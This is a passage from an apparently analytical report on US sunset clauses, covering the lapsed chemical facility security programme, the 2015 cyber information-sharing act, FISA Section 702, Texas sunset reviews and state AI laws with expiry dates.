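The agency had also been vetting about 9,000 names a month, so by November companies had granted or refused access to about 36,000 people without a check. Murray thought that vetting would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among them. The Department of Homeland Security later reported that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, Murray's estimate is plausible, though only just. A match did not prove that the person was planning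 an attack.

In September 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to pass the House bill, which would have extended the law only until July 2025. The Senate did not pass it.

### The chemical programme in late 2026

The programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, examined what remained of it. About 3,200 high-risk plants now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA officials told the auditors that the agency could no longer collect the information needed to identify high-risk plants, and that ending the vetting had left a significant risk of an insider attack.

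In September 2024, 14 months after the law expired, the agency still had 214 people working on chemical security, 96 per cent of its authorised posts. A year later it had 52. The GAO attributed the fall to the government-wide workforce cuts of 2025, so the expiry alone did not cause it.

The lapse may have made the remaining work easier to cut, since no statute required inspections any more. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) suggested that the administration wanted to drop even ChemLock because it was associated with the expired programme. By 2026 CISA had stopped most of ChemLock's site assessments.

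Companies told the auditors that they had lost trusted contacts and no longer knew whom to call. One company recalled an illegal campfire that spread to a plant's perimeter fence. Its contact at the agency brought in the police, the fire department and the railway that owned the land next door, which the company said it would not have known how to do alone. The auditors interviewed six companies and three trade associations, too few to represent the industry, but the specialised staff they described was in fact gone.

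The lapse also made the programme harder to evaluate. The agency has never assessed the effects of ending it, and it no longer keeps the old inspection records in a form the auditors could use. Anyone who wants to revive the law, or to show that plants manage without it, has therefore lost much of the evidence.

The GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to have staff vetted voluntarily, and noted that the old vetting service had cost only about $500,000 a year. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. Some of these problems are real, because a voluntary scheme might attract far more plants than the 3,200 that once had to take part. When Congress let the law expire, it ended the vetting service, which companies missed most and could not replace.

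### The 2015 cyber act and its lapse

A company that detects a cyberattack can help others by sharing what it found, such as the address of a server the attackers used. But customers may sue over the sharing, and rivals that exchange information may face claims under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share such signs of an attack with the government or each other. Sharing under the act is voluntary, so companies may go on sharing when it lapses, but without that protection.

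The act expired on 30 September 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee had voted unanimously to extend it to 2035. In the Senate, Peters sponsored two bipartisan bills to do the same, and a draft federal AI bill later included the same extension.

Rand Paul had by then become chairman of the Senate committee, and he cancelled a meeting at which, according to Peters, members had expected to vote on renewal. This time his condition for renewal was an amendment forbidding officials to pressure social media companies into restricting what people post. He cited the FBI's contacts with Twitter and Facebook. He had also been angry that CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election during the Biden administration.

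The act and the agency share the initials CISA, and Peters accused Paul of confusing the two. Whether or not he did, the act covers technical information about attacks, not opinions on social media. Government pressure on platforms is a serious subject, but Congress could have addressed it in a separate bill.

Congress also failed to pass the spending bills due by the same date. Part of the government shut down, and supporters had no spending act to attach an extension to. One of Peters's bills, introduced during the shutdown, would have made the protection retroactive to cover companies that had shared information during the gap.

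Congress revived the act that November, in the spending law that ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. A later extension ran to the end of September 2026. President Trump signed the next stopgap spending law on 2 September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). It moved the act's expiry date to 11 December and extended two other federal technology programmes to the same day (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

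On 8 December House leaders introduced another stopgap, which would extend the act to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak reports "a handful".

### What happened to sharing during the gap

Industry groups and federal officials had warned that a lapse could make companies keep information about attacks to themselves. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange such information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change".

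Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share threat information or from sharing more. He also thought the long dispute had distracted people from other problems in cybersecurity policy. He noticed fewer government alerts, but he blamed staff and funding cuts, not the lapse.

His view is one person's impression, and his members were already committed to sharing. Nobody seems to have published counts from before and after the lapse, and a company that decides not to share leaves little trace. Still, the effect was probably small, because established members had contracts, routines and trusted contacts that did not depend on the expiry date. They may also have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it did within weeks.

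Companies could not make up for the lapse of the chemical rules in the same way. Plants could keep their fences, but they could not replace government inspections or search the government's watchlist. A lapse therefore does more harm when a law orders the government to do something than when it removes a risk from something companies already want to do.

Daniel wants Congress to renew the cyber act for a few years in its current form and use that time to update it for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. That work has to wait as long as Congress extends the act for only a few months at a time.

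### Why wide support was not enough

Paul could block the renewal alone in July 2023 because Peters asked for it so late. The House had voted 409 to 1, so supporters in the Senate would almost certainly have had the 60 votes for cloture. But a cloture motion has a two-day wait, so one filed on the afternoon of 26 July could not have come to a vote before 28 July, the day after the law expired. The Senate was also in the middle of its annual defence bill and about to leave for the summer.

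That explains why the law lapsed but not why it stayed lapsed. Senate leaders could have set aside several days for cloture at any time since the autumn of 2023. They did not, probably because the rules mattered greatly to a few thousand plants but hardly at all to voters. A senator willing to object repeatedly can block a bill that a large majority supports if the majority does not think it is worth a week of the Senate's time.

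The expiry dates mattered as well. The cyber act expires when government funding does, so it has lapsed during a fight over spending, but each stopgap funding bill has also been a chance to revive it. Funding bills extended the chemical programme in the same way from 2009 to 2014. It later had a July expiry date, when no such bill was due. Congress could still have revived it in a spending act after it lapsed, so a September date would have helped but would not have guaranteed renewal.

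Supporters also made mistakes. The House began work three weeks before the chemical deadline and rejected improvements to save time, so it gave up the chance to review the law, which lapsed anyway. Peters could have accepted Paul's duplication bill, which Peters's own committee had approved. His refusal was reasonable, because a senator who wins a concession with one objection has reason to object again, and two years later Paul did demand concessions over the cyber act.

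The chemical law and the independent counsel law both expired under their sunset clauses. Hardly anyone had wanted to save the independent counsel law, but the House had voted almost unanimously to extend the chemical law, which then lapsed without a Senate hearing. A law's expiry is therefore poor evidence of what most legislators thought of it. The government also had no replacement ready for the chemical law comparable to the special counsel rules. CISA could offer the plants only a voluntary service, which it admitted was no substitute.

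Business groups are now trying to renew the cyber act through the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as essential. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, counted 35 industry groups that supported a long extension. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the defence bill. The Trump administration also wants a renewal of several years.

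Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, so he will no longer be able to keep a renewal off the committee's agenda. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who co-sponsored one of the ten-year bills, is likely to replace him. Paul will still be able to refuse unanimous consent on the Senate floor, as he did to stop the chemical bill in 2023, when his party was in the minority.

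## Section 702 surveillance: an expiry date that has led to repeated renewal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress passed it in 2008 with a sunset clause and extended it seven times, four times for less than four months. The agencies that use it and every president since have pressed for renewal. It still expired on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not restored it by early December, although the surveillance has continued.

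### What the agencies may collect

Ordinarily, FISA requires the government to persuade a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removes that step for foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets the procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. The court can approve it for up to a year. The agencies can then order phone, email and internet companies to hand over the communications of anyone they reasonably believe to be a foreigner outside the country. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages of Americans in touch with a target, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Most fights over renewal have been about these searches.

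The power began as a temporary measure. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration monitored international communications outside FISA, and it sought the FISA court's approval only after the programme became public in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) reports that the court began to insist on approving each target in 2007, and the administration asked Congress for relief. Congress passed a 180-day law that August, let it lapse in February 2008, and enacted Section 702 that July with an expiry date at the end of 2012.

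### The renewals from 2012 to 2024

| Renewal | House | Senate | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | 31 December 2023 | First statutory rules on FBI searches |
| December 2023, inside the annual defence act | 310–118 | 87–13 | 19 April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter rules on FBI searches; wider collection |

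The Senate took up the 2012 renewal on 27 December, four days before the deadline. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, proposed an amendment requiring the agencies to report on how the surveillance affected Americans' privacy, but it failed by 52 votes to 43. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, argued that any amendment would send the bill back to the House with no time left. Six months after the Senate vote, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed the public how the surveillance worked.

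Critics did better in January 2018, after a stopgap spending act had extended the power past its December deadline. The new law required a court order before the FBI could read the results of certain searches about Americans in criminal cases unrelated to national security. It also barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mentioned a target unless they first gave Congress 30 days' notice or faced an emergency. The NSA had stopped that practice the year before. The House rejected a broader warrant requirement by 233 votes to 183, and the Senate ended debate with exactly the 60 votes it needed.

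By late 2023 the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees, which share responsibility for Section 702, disagreed so badly that each approved its own bill, as CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* describes. Only the Judiciary Committee's bill required a warrant. Congress put off the choice by adding a short-term extension to the defence act.

The following April, the amendment to add the warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Speaker Mike Johnson had already cut the renewal from five years to two because 19 Republicans had kept the bill off the floor. Some of them hoped that Donald Trump would be president by the next deadline. The Senate passed the bill minutes after the old authority expired.

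Under the 2024 act, an FBI employee needs a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for an American. Searches for politicians or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director. The act banned searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions, and ended the collection of messages that only mention a target. But the administration also gained from the deadline, because the act let the agencies collect information on drug trafficking, use the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States, and demand help from any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants.

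### How the power expired in 2026

In February 2026, ahead of the next deadline, President Trump asked Congress for a clean extension, meaning one with no changes to the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026). In April, Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one. After 2 a.m., the House instead passed a ten-day extension by voice vote.

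On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal bill by 235 votes to 191. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reported that 22 Republicans voted against it and 42 Democrats voted for it. The Senate did not take it up in time, so the next day Congress postponed the expiry again, to 12 June.

In early June the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, seemed close to agreeing to extend Section 702 for three more years. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred several of Trump's perceived enemies to prosecutors over their mortgages. Democrats who had always supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was due to take charge. A motion to take up the long extension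 failed 47 to 52, with seven Republicans against it, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026).

The House rejected a final short-term extension on 11 June by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a firm defender of the programme, compared Pulte's prospective access to Americans' data to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Hours after the vote, Trump named a different candidate for the permanent post, but the House had left for a recess.

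### Why a lapse did not stop the surveillance

The savings clause in the 2008 act keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating. That risk looks small. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that the savings clause also preserves the protection for companies acting on existing orders. It cites a 2008 ruling in which the FISA court held that it could still enforce orders issued under the 180-day law after that law had expired.

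After March, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the person works for a foreign power. It could not obtain such orders for 350,000 people. Most members of both parties therefore regard the permanent policy that takes over at expiry as unacceptable, whereas opponents of the independent counsel law could readily accept special counsels.

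Officials have told Congress what harm they expect if Section 702 lapses. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) repeats the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and even if it is correct, the briefing might be nearly as good without the programme. Still, members do not want to have voted against the programme shortly before an attack.

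The savings clause postponed the effects of the lapse, which relieved the pressure on Congress. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) described how members had turned to other business a month after the lapse. Trump had meanwhile announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had already written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for plans to collect the same intelligence by other means, including a draft executive order if necessary. Like the special counsel rules of 1999, such an order would be the executive branch's own replacement for an expired law.

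### The surveillance powers that lapsed in March 2020

Three other surveillance powers expired on 15 March 2020, and Congress has not restored them. The best known was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from the FISA court. The NSA had used it to collect the records of most Americans' phone calls, a programme that Snowden exposed. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, after letting the section lapse for about two days. The other two powers allowed wiretaps that followed a suspect from phone to phone, and surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group.

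The House passed a renewal by 278 votes to 136 four days before the deadline. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16, with an amendment giving independent advisers a larger role before the FISA court. A proposal to require a warrant for Americans' web browsing records won 59 Senate votes, one short of the 60 it needed.

The executive branch then withdrew its support. The Justice Department objected to the Senate's changes, and Trump, angry that the FBI had used a different part of FISA to surveil a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto. House leaders cancelled the vote.

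The expiry of Section 215 was also less disruptive. The NSA had already stopped using the narrower phone records programme that replaced bulk collection, and the FBI could often get business records with a subpoena. A savings clause let the FBI keep using the old powers for investigations already under way. Without the president's backing or an obvious harm from expiry, majority support was not enough to renew Section 215.

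### What legislators gained from the deadlines

Defenders of sunset clauses argue that these clauses give legislators bargaining power, because an agency that needs a vote by a fixed date has to offer something in return. The history of Section 702 partly supports this. Congress has generally changed the section only when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 study, and the rules on FBI searches date from the renewals of 2018 and 2024.

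Some disclosures also came as deadlines approached. In July 2012 the Director of National Intelligence's office let Wyden reveal that the FISA court had, at least once, found some of the collection unconstitutional. In May 2023, seven months before another deadline, the government released a court opinion on the FBI's misuse of its search powers. *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them aimed at racial justice protesters, people at the Capitol riot and donors to a congressional campaign. The deadline may not have forced the release, since a 2015 law already required the government to review important court opinions for publication, but the news arrived when Congress was about to vote.

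The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall probably came from approval rules that the FBI adopted before Congress put them into the 2024 act. The prospect of a difficult renewal may have encouraged the FBI to adopt them, but the court's criticism may have too. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

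The clearest trade took place in April 2026, when one senator's objection could have delayed a short-term extension. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that Wyden agreed to support the extension after Cotton and Warner promised to press for publication of the court's March opinion. Their letter asked the government to publish it within 15 days. The extension took effect at once, but Wyden had secured only a request, and the opinion was still secret more than seven months later.

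Critics object that Congress has rarely used these deadlines to examine the programme. It voted in the last days of 2012, as part of a huge defence bill in 2023, and in the middle of the night in April 2026. PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) quotes Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, asking the House that night, "Who the hell is running this place?" Even Himes, who wanted the power renewed, called it a shame that Republicans had not used the process to debate bipartisan reforms. Short-term extensions make this worse because members spend each one negotiating the next.

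The objection is right about the votes but not about the months before them. Committees held hearings and wrote rival bills throughout 2023, and that work shows in the detailed rules on FBI searches that Congress passed in 2024. Without a deadline, the warrant requirement would probably not have come within one vote of passing the House. The deadlines have led Congress to adopt procedures that the agencies could accept, but the agencies have defeated the warrant requirement, the change they resist most, at every renewal.

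That may be because, until 2026, nobody believed that Congress would let the power expire. Members of both parties now want to restore it before the new Congress meets, probably in the defence bill. Himes has urged them to hurry, warning that in early 2027 "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Privacy groups want Congress to wait for the same reason. In a letter, 27 organisations asked leaders to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Both sides evidently think that reformers have more leverage after the power has expired than when it is about to expire.

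### A power and a check on power

Section 702 gives the executive a surveillance power it wants, so at each deadline the people with the most to lose were officials with classified briefings, full-time staff and access to every member of Congress. When the power expired anyway, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the Central Intelligence Agency wrote to Congress within five months asking for it back. By 1999 the independent counsel law had no comparable defender inside the government.

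The lapse also shows that an expiry date can restrain the executive. Democrats could oppose Pulte by withholding their votes, without having to pass a bill that Trump would have vetoed. In 1999, congressional inaction had the opposite effect, because it ended the Independent Counsel Act, which had restrained the executive.

The 2024 act set expiry dates for both the surveillance power and a check on it. It required the FBI to audit every search for an American within 180 days, but that duty would end after two years, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own auditing process. The agencies had much more reason to lobby for renewing the surveillance power than for renewing the audits.

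## Texas agencies: expiry dates with a permanent review staff

Congress studied Section 702 surveillance closely before some deadlines and hardly at all before others, because the sunset clause did not require a review. Many American states have sunset laws that set expiry dates for a list of state agencies and require auditors or legislative staff to review each agency before its date.

### From Colorado to 36 states

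Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Common Cause, the campaign group that later supported the independent counsel law and then turned against it, wrote a model bill that most states broadly followed. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, counts 36 adoptions by the end of 1981, including four in 1976 and 19 in 1977. Reviews took place every four to 12 years, depending on the state.

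Supporters of sunset laws hoped to close agencies that had outlived their purpose, but they mainly wanted legislators to review the rest properly. By January 1989 the states had ended at least 325 agencies and boards, according to Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990). He found that reforms were much more common than closures. Some states also created agencies faster than they closed them. Florida, for example, ended 90 under its sunset law and set up 104 new ones.

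### Why many states gave up

Twelve of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws by the time of Kearney's survey. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, two years after adopting it, and Mississippi's ended in 1984.

Kearney found that, apart from Illinois, the states that dropped out had legislatures poorly equipped for the work, with part-time members and few professional staff. An earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson found that such legislatures were also the most likely to adopt sunset laws, probably because they needed the most help supervising the executive.

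Cost was the other common complaint. South Carolina repealed its law in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Some states gave up sunset reviews after closing many agencies. Illinois had ended 50 and Arkansas 28. Baugus and Bose (2015) suggest in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that the early rounds may have dealt with the worst cases, leaving less to gain from later ones.

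The number of states that still have a sunset law is uncertain because definitions vary. In a 2001 survey, 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried a sunset process, and half of those had dropped it. Baugus and Bose, working from a 2010 table, list only five repeals, but they count states as having sunset laws even if they review agencies irregularly or only attach expiry dates to particular laws. Florida abandoned its process in 2011, while Nevada, which had earlier dropped its own, created a new review subcommittee that year, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

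### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977 and still has it. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the reviews, has 12 members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, appoints five senators and a member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public. About 30 permanent staff do the research. The legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years, so most of the work happens while legislators are away.

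The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies due for review by 2037, an average of 22 every two years. The timetable leaves out most courts and universities. A few bodies on it, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed but cannot be abolished.

A review begins in the autumn of an odd-numbered year, when each agency due for one submits a report on itself, with performance data and the problems it knows about. The staff then study the agency for three to eight months. They interview its employees, look at how other states do the same job and invite public comments. These comments stay confidential, so nurses or plumbers can criticise their licensing board without the board finding out.

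The staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. The Sunset Act also requires them to consider whether other agencies duplicate its work, whether lighter rules would protect the public equally well, and whether closing it would cost the state federal money. Under a recent addition to the Act, they also consider how the agency oversees any artificial intelligence it uses.

After the staff publish their findings, the commission holds a public hearing where the agency replies and anyone may testify. About a month later, the members vote on each recommendation, including whether the agency should continue. If a change needs no new law, the commission can direct the agency's managers to make it. Legislative lawyers put the other changes into a bill for that agency, which goes through the ordinary process and usually sets a new expiry date 12 years away. If no bill passes, the agency has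 a year to close down. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* explains that the agency keeps its full powers during that year.

Legislators therefore start the session with a draft bill, published research and a record of what critics and the agency think. The senators who tried to save the independent counsel law in 1999 had to write their own bill.

### What the commission has closed and saved

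The commission counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. The state abolished 42 of these bodies outright and merged another 54 into other agencies or transferred their work, so roughly one review in six was followed by closure or merger. The commission publishes no total for agencies continued. The remaining 507 or so reviews do not give that total, because many agencies have been reviewed more than once and some could never have been abolished.

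The Sunset Advisory Commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission itself. This total is a sum of forecasts. The commission has explained that it relies on fiscal notes, the official estimates of what a bill will cost or save, and its method does not include checking them against later spending. In 2025 it expected its latest reviews to save a net $135 million over the next five years, and it immediately added that amount to the total. Nearly all of those savings depend on the prison system placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster.

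The 17-to-1 ratio also leaves out the time agencies spend responding to reviews. That burden was one reason Texas nearly abolished the process in 1993. McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* describes how Governor Ann Richards was trying to reform insurance regulation when the insurance agency came up for review. Her appointees complained that the commission's requests for information took up much of their staff's time, while lobbyists used the review to undo her changes. She called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". The lieutenant governor and the speaker also wanted to end it.

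Her complaint about lobbyists is more serious than the one about staff time. The legislature must pass a bill to keep an agency, so anyone with an unrelated proposal has a reason to attach it to that bill. McNeely notes that the review of the Public Utility Commission turned into a fight over whether to deregulate telephone companies.

The threat of closure is real, though Texas seldom closes an important agency. In 1993 the legislature passed no bill to renew the state's dental board, and the board lapsed. Texas had a dental board again by 2016, when the sunset commission reviewed it. In 2025 neither bill to renew the Texas Lottery Commission passed. Reviewers had found that the agency often played a passive role in critical functions. The lottery continued because another act moved it to the state's licensing department and set a new expiry date of 1 September 2029.

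### The Medical Board in 2017

In the 2016–17 round, the commission reviewed the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four boards that licensed psychologists, counsellors, social workers, and marriage and family therapists. No influential legislator wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The commission had settled its recommendations on the Medical Board by January 2017, and several of them became law in other bills that spring. But the board's renewal bill, H.B. 3040, failed, and the session ended without a new expiry date for any of the five boards.

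Legislators usually prepare for such failures with a "safety net" bill that postpones the expiry date for any agency whose own bill has died. The House version would have given the five boards another two years, but it was easier to delay because it was on the ordinary House calendar instead of the one for major bills. The Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, blocked it shortly before a procedural deadline, and the boards then depended on the Senate.

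On 17 May, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick named two bills that the House would have to pass to avoid a special session (The Texas Tribune, 2017). One would have made cities and counties get voters' approval for larger property tax increases. The other would have regulated which bathrooms transgender Texans could use. The House did not give him what he wanted, and Patrick refused to pass the renewals (Community Impact, 2017). The regular session ended on 29 May. House members of the commission accused the Senate of playing games with Texans' health and safety, and Van Taylor, a Republican senator, blamed the House for creating the crisis.

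Governor Greg Abbott then called a special session for July and put the renewals first on the agenda, ahead of 19 other items that included the bathroom bill. The Senate had to pass the renewals before it could take up the rest. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Senate moves to fast-track special session agenda* (2017) describes Patrick rushing through the same kind of bills he had held back in May, over the objections of Senate Democrats. The House approved the renewals unanimously on 11 August, and Abbott signed them within hours. Patrick had used the deadline to get another month of debate, but he still lacked the votes, and the session ended on 15 August without passing either the bathroom bill or the property tax limits.

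His leverage came from what would happen if the renewal failed. The Medical Board would have had a year to wind down, but the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* reports that the Medical Practice Act, under which doctors are licensed, would have ended on 1 September 2017. Joey Longley, a former director of the commission's staff, told The Texas Tribune that without the act "anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor". No governor could accept that, which made the renewal both practically certain to pass eventually and worth holding up. Something similar had happened in Texas in 2009, when a safety net bill failed, leaving the transport department at risk, and a special session followed. US senators have used Section 702 deadlines to bargain in much the same way.

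The permanent staff made the delay less damaging. S.B. 20, passed in the special session, gave the five boards until September 2019 and provided for a further, limited review. When the staff returned to the Medical Board, they concentrated on whether the January 2017 recommendations were still appropriate instead of starting again (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2018). The legislature later merged the four mental health boards under one new council, acting on the commission's findings of backlogs in licensing and complaints. The independent counsels worked from temporary offices and left no comparable staff after 1999.

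But the commission's staff could not extend an expiry date or bring a bill to a vote. They had given their answer on whether Texas needed the Medical Board, and Patrick was bargaining over a different issue.

### What comparative studies have found

Much of the early evidence on sunset laws came from their supporters. In a Common Cause survey for a 1982 report, two-thirds of respondents from states with sunset laws named greater efficiency and accountability as main benefits, according to an extract in the Alaska Legislature's committee files. Legislators in at least one-sixth of those states had documented savings. The survey is weak evidence that government improved, because it recorded opinions and Common Cause had written the model bill.

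Baugus and Bose counted the outcomes of 505 reviews across 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures let 104 boards or laws end, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the figure falls to about 11 per cent. Texas ended 14 of 79, while Alaska, Arizona and Connecticut ended none. Baugus and Bose had expected legislators to use the threat of closure to extract donations and favours from the regulated professions, but they found little evidence of this. They concluded that sunset reviews mainly give part-time legislatures a way to bargain with agencies that otherwise follow the governor, and that occasional closures are enough to keep the threat credible.

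Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found a compatible result in state spending and employment data. States with sunset programmes spent less and provided more services. Because few agencies closed, he attributed this to closer supervision of officials. The effect was strongest in states that reviewed every agency. His simpler comparison of average spending, which Baugus and Bose also quote, showed no significant difference between states with and without sunset laws.

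Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared the review procedures of all 50 states and found that sunset provisions reduced the level of regulation more than any other procedure. This reduction is a benefit only if the rules that disappeared were not worth having, which cannot be determined from the amount of regulation alone.

The largest claims come from *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), a study of state income per head from the 1960s to the early 2020s. The study first compared growth in states that adopted sunset laws with growth over the same years in states that had not, assuming that the two groups would have grown alike without the laws. This gave an estimated increase of 59.8 per cent, or $14,000 a person. Another version, which Quandt summarised for the Archbridge Institute, gives about 27 per cent within ten years,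 and less when poorly matched states are left out.

Even the smaller figure is hard to believe as the effect of reviewing state agencies. The states with early sunset laws included Texas, Florida and Arizona, while those without them included New York, Michigan and Ohio, so the estimate may largely reflect the movement of people and industry to the South and West. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that presents the study as a guide to designing effective sunset laws.

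Quandt and Jones then ran a stricter test, a synthetic control. For each state, they built a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the law, and compared the two afterwards. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Its law is unusually strict because it covers regulations as well as agencies. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, each new regulation expires within a year unless the legislature renews it. A single state is weak evidence, because anything else that helped Tennessee's economy after it adopted the law in 1991 would also raise that figure.

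## AI laws and bills with an expiry date

Utah's first general law on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date of 1 May 2025. This one-year limit is similar to Tennessee's limit on new regulations.

The act required people in licensed professions, such as doctors, to tell clients prominently when generative AI was answering them. Other businesses had to disclose this only if a customer asked. The act also allowed looser regulation by creating an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements to relax state rules or reduce penalties for companies while they test products.

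In early 2025, Utah's legislators narrowed the act's disclosure rule through S.B. 226. Licensed professionals now have to disclose without being asked only in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving health or financial data, and other businesses have to disclose only in reply to a clear question. S.B. 332 moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. The legislators amended the law before it expired, much as Congress did with the independent counsel law in 1983, but they cannot have learned much about how the rule worked in less than a year.

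The session from January to March 2027 is the Utah legislature's last regular chance to renew the act, unless it moves the expiry date again. If the act expires, Utah's ordinary consumer protection law will still forbid businesses to deceive customers, but the specific duty to disclose AI will end. Companies will also lose the office that can relax rules for them, so even a business that would like to stop disclosing may want the act renewed.

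### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three other state laws regulate frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold set in law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the news site The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

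All three laws appear to be permanent. California's has a review clause instead of a sunset clause. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, but the law stays in force whatever the department recommends.

Opponents of these laws therefore need the state legislature to repeal them, or Congress to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. Several of the expiry dates in federal AI proposals limit how long that preemption would last.

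### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

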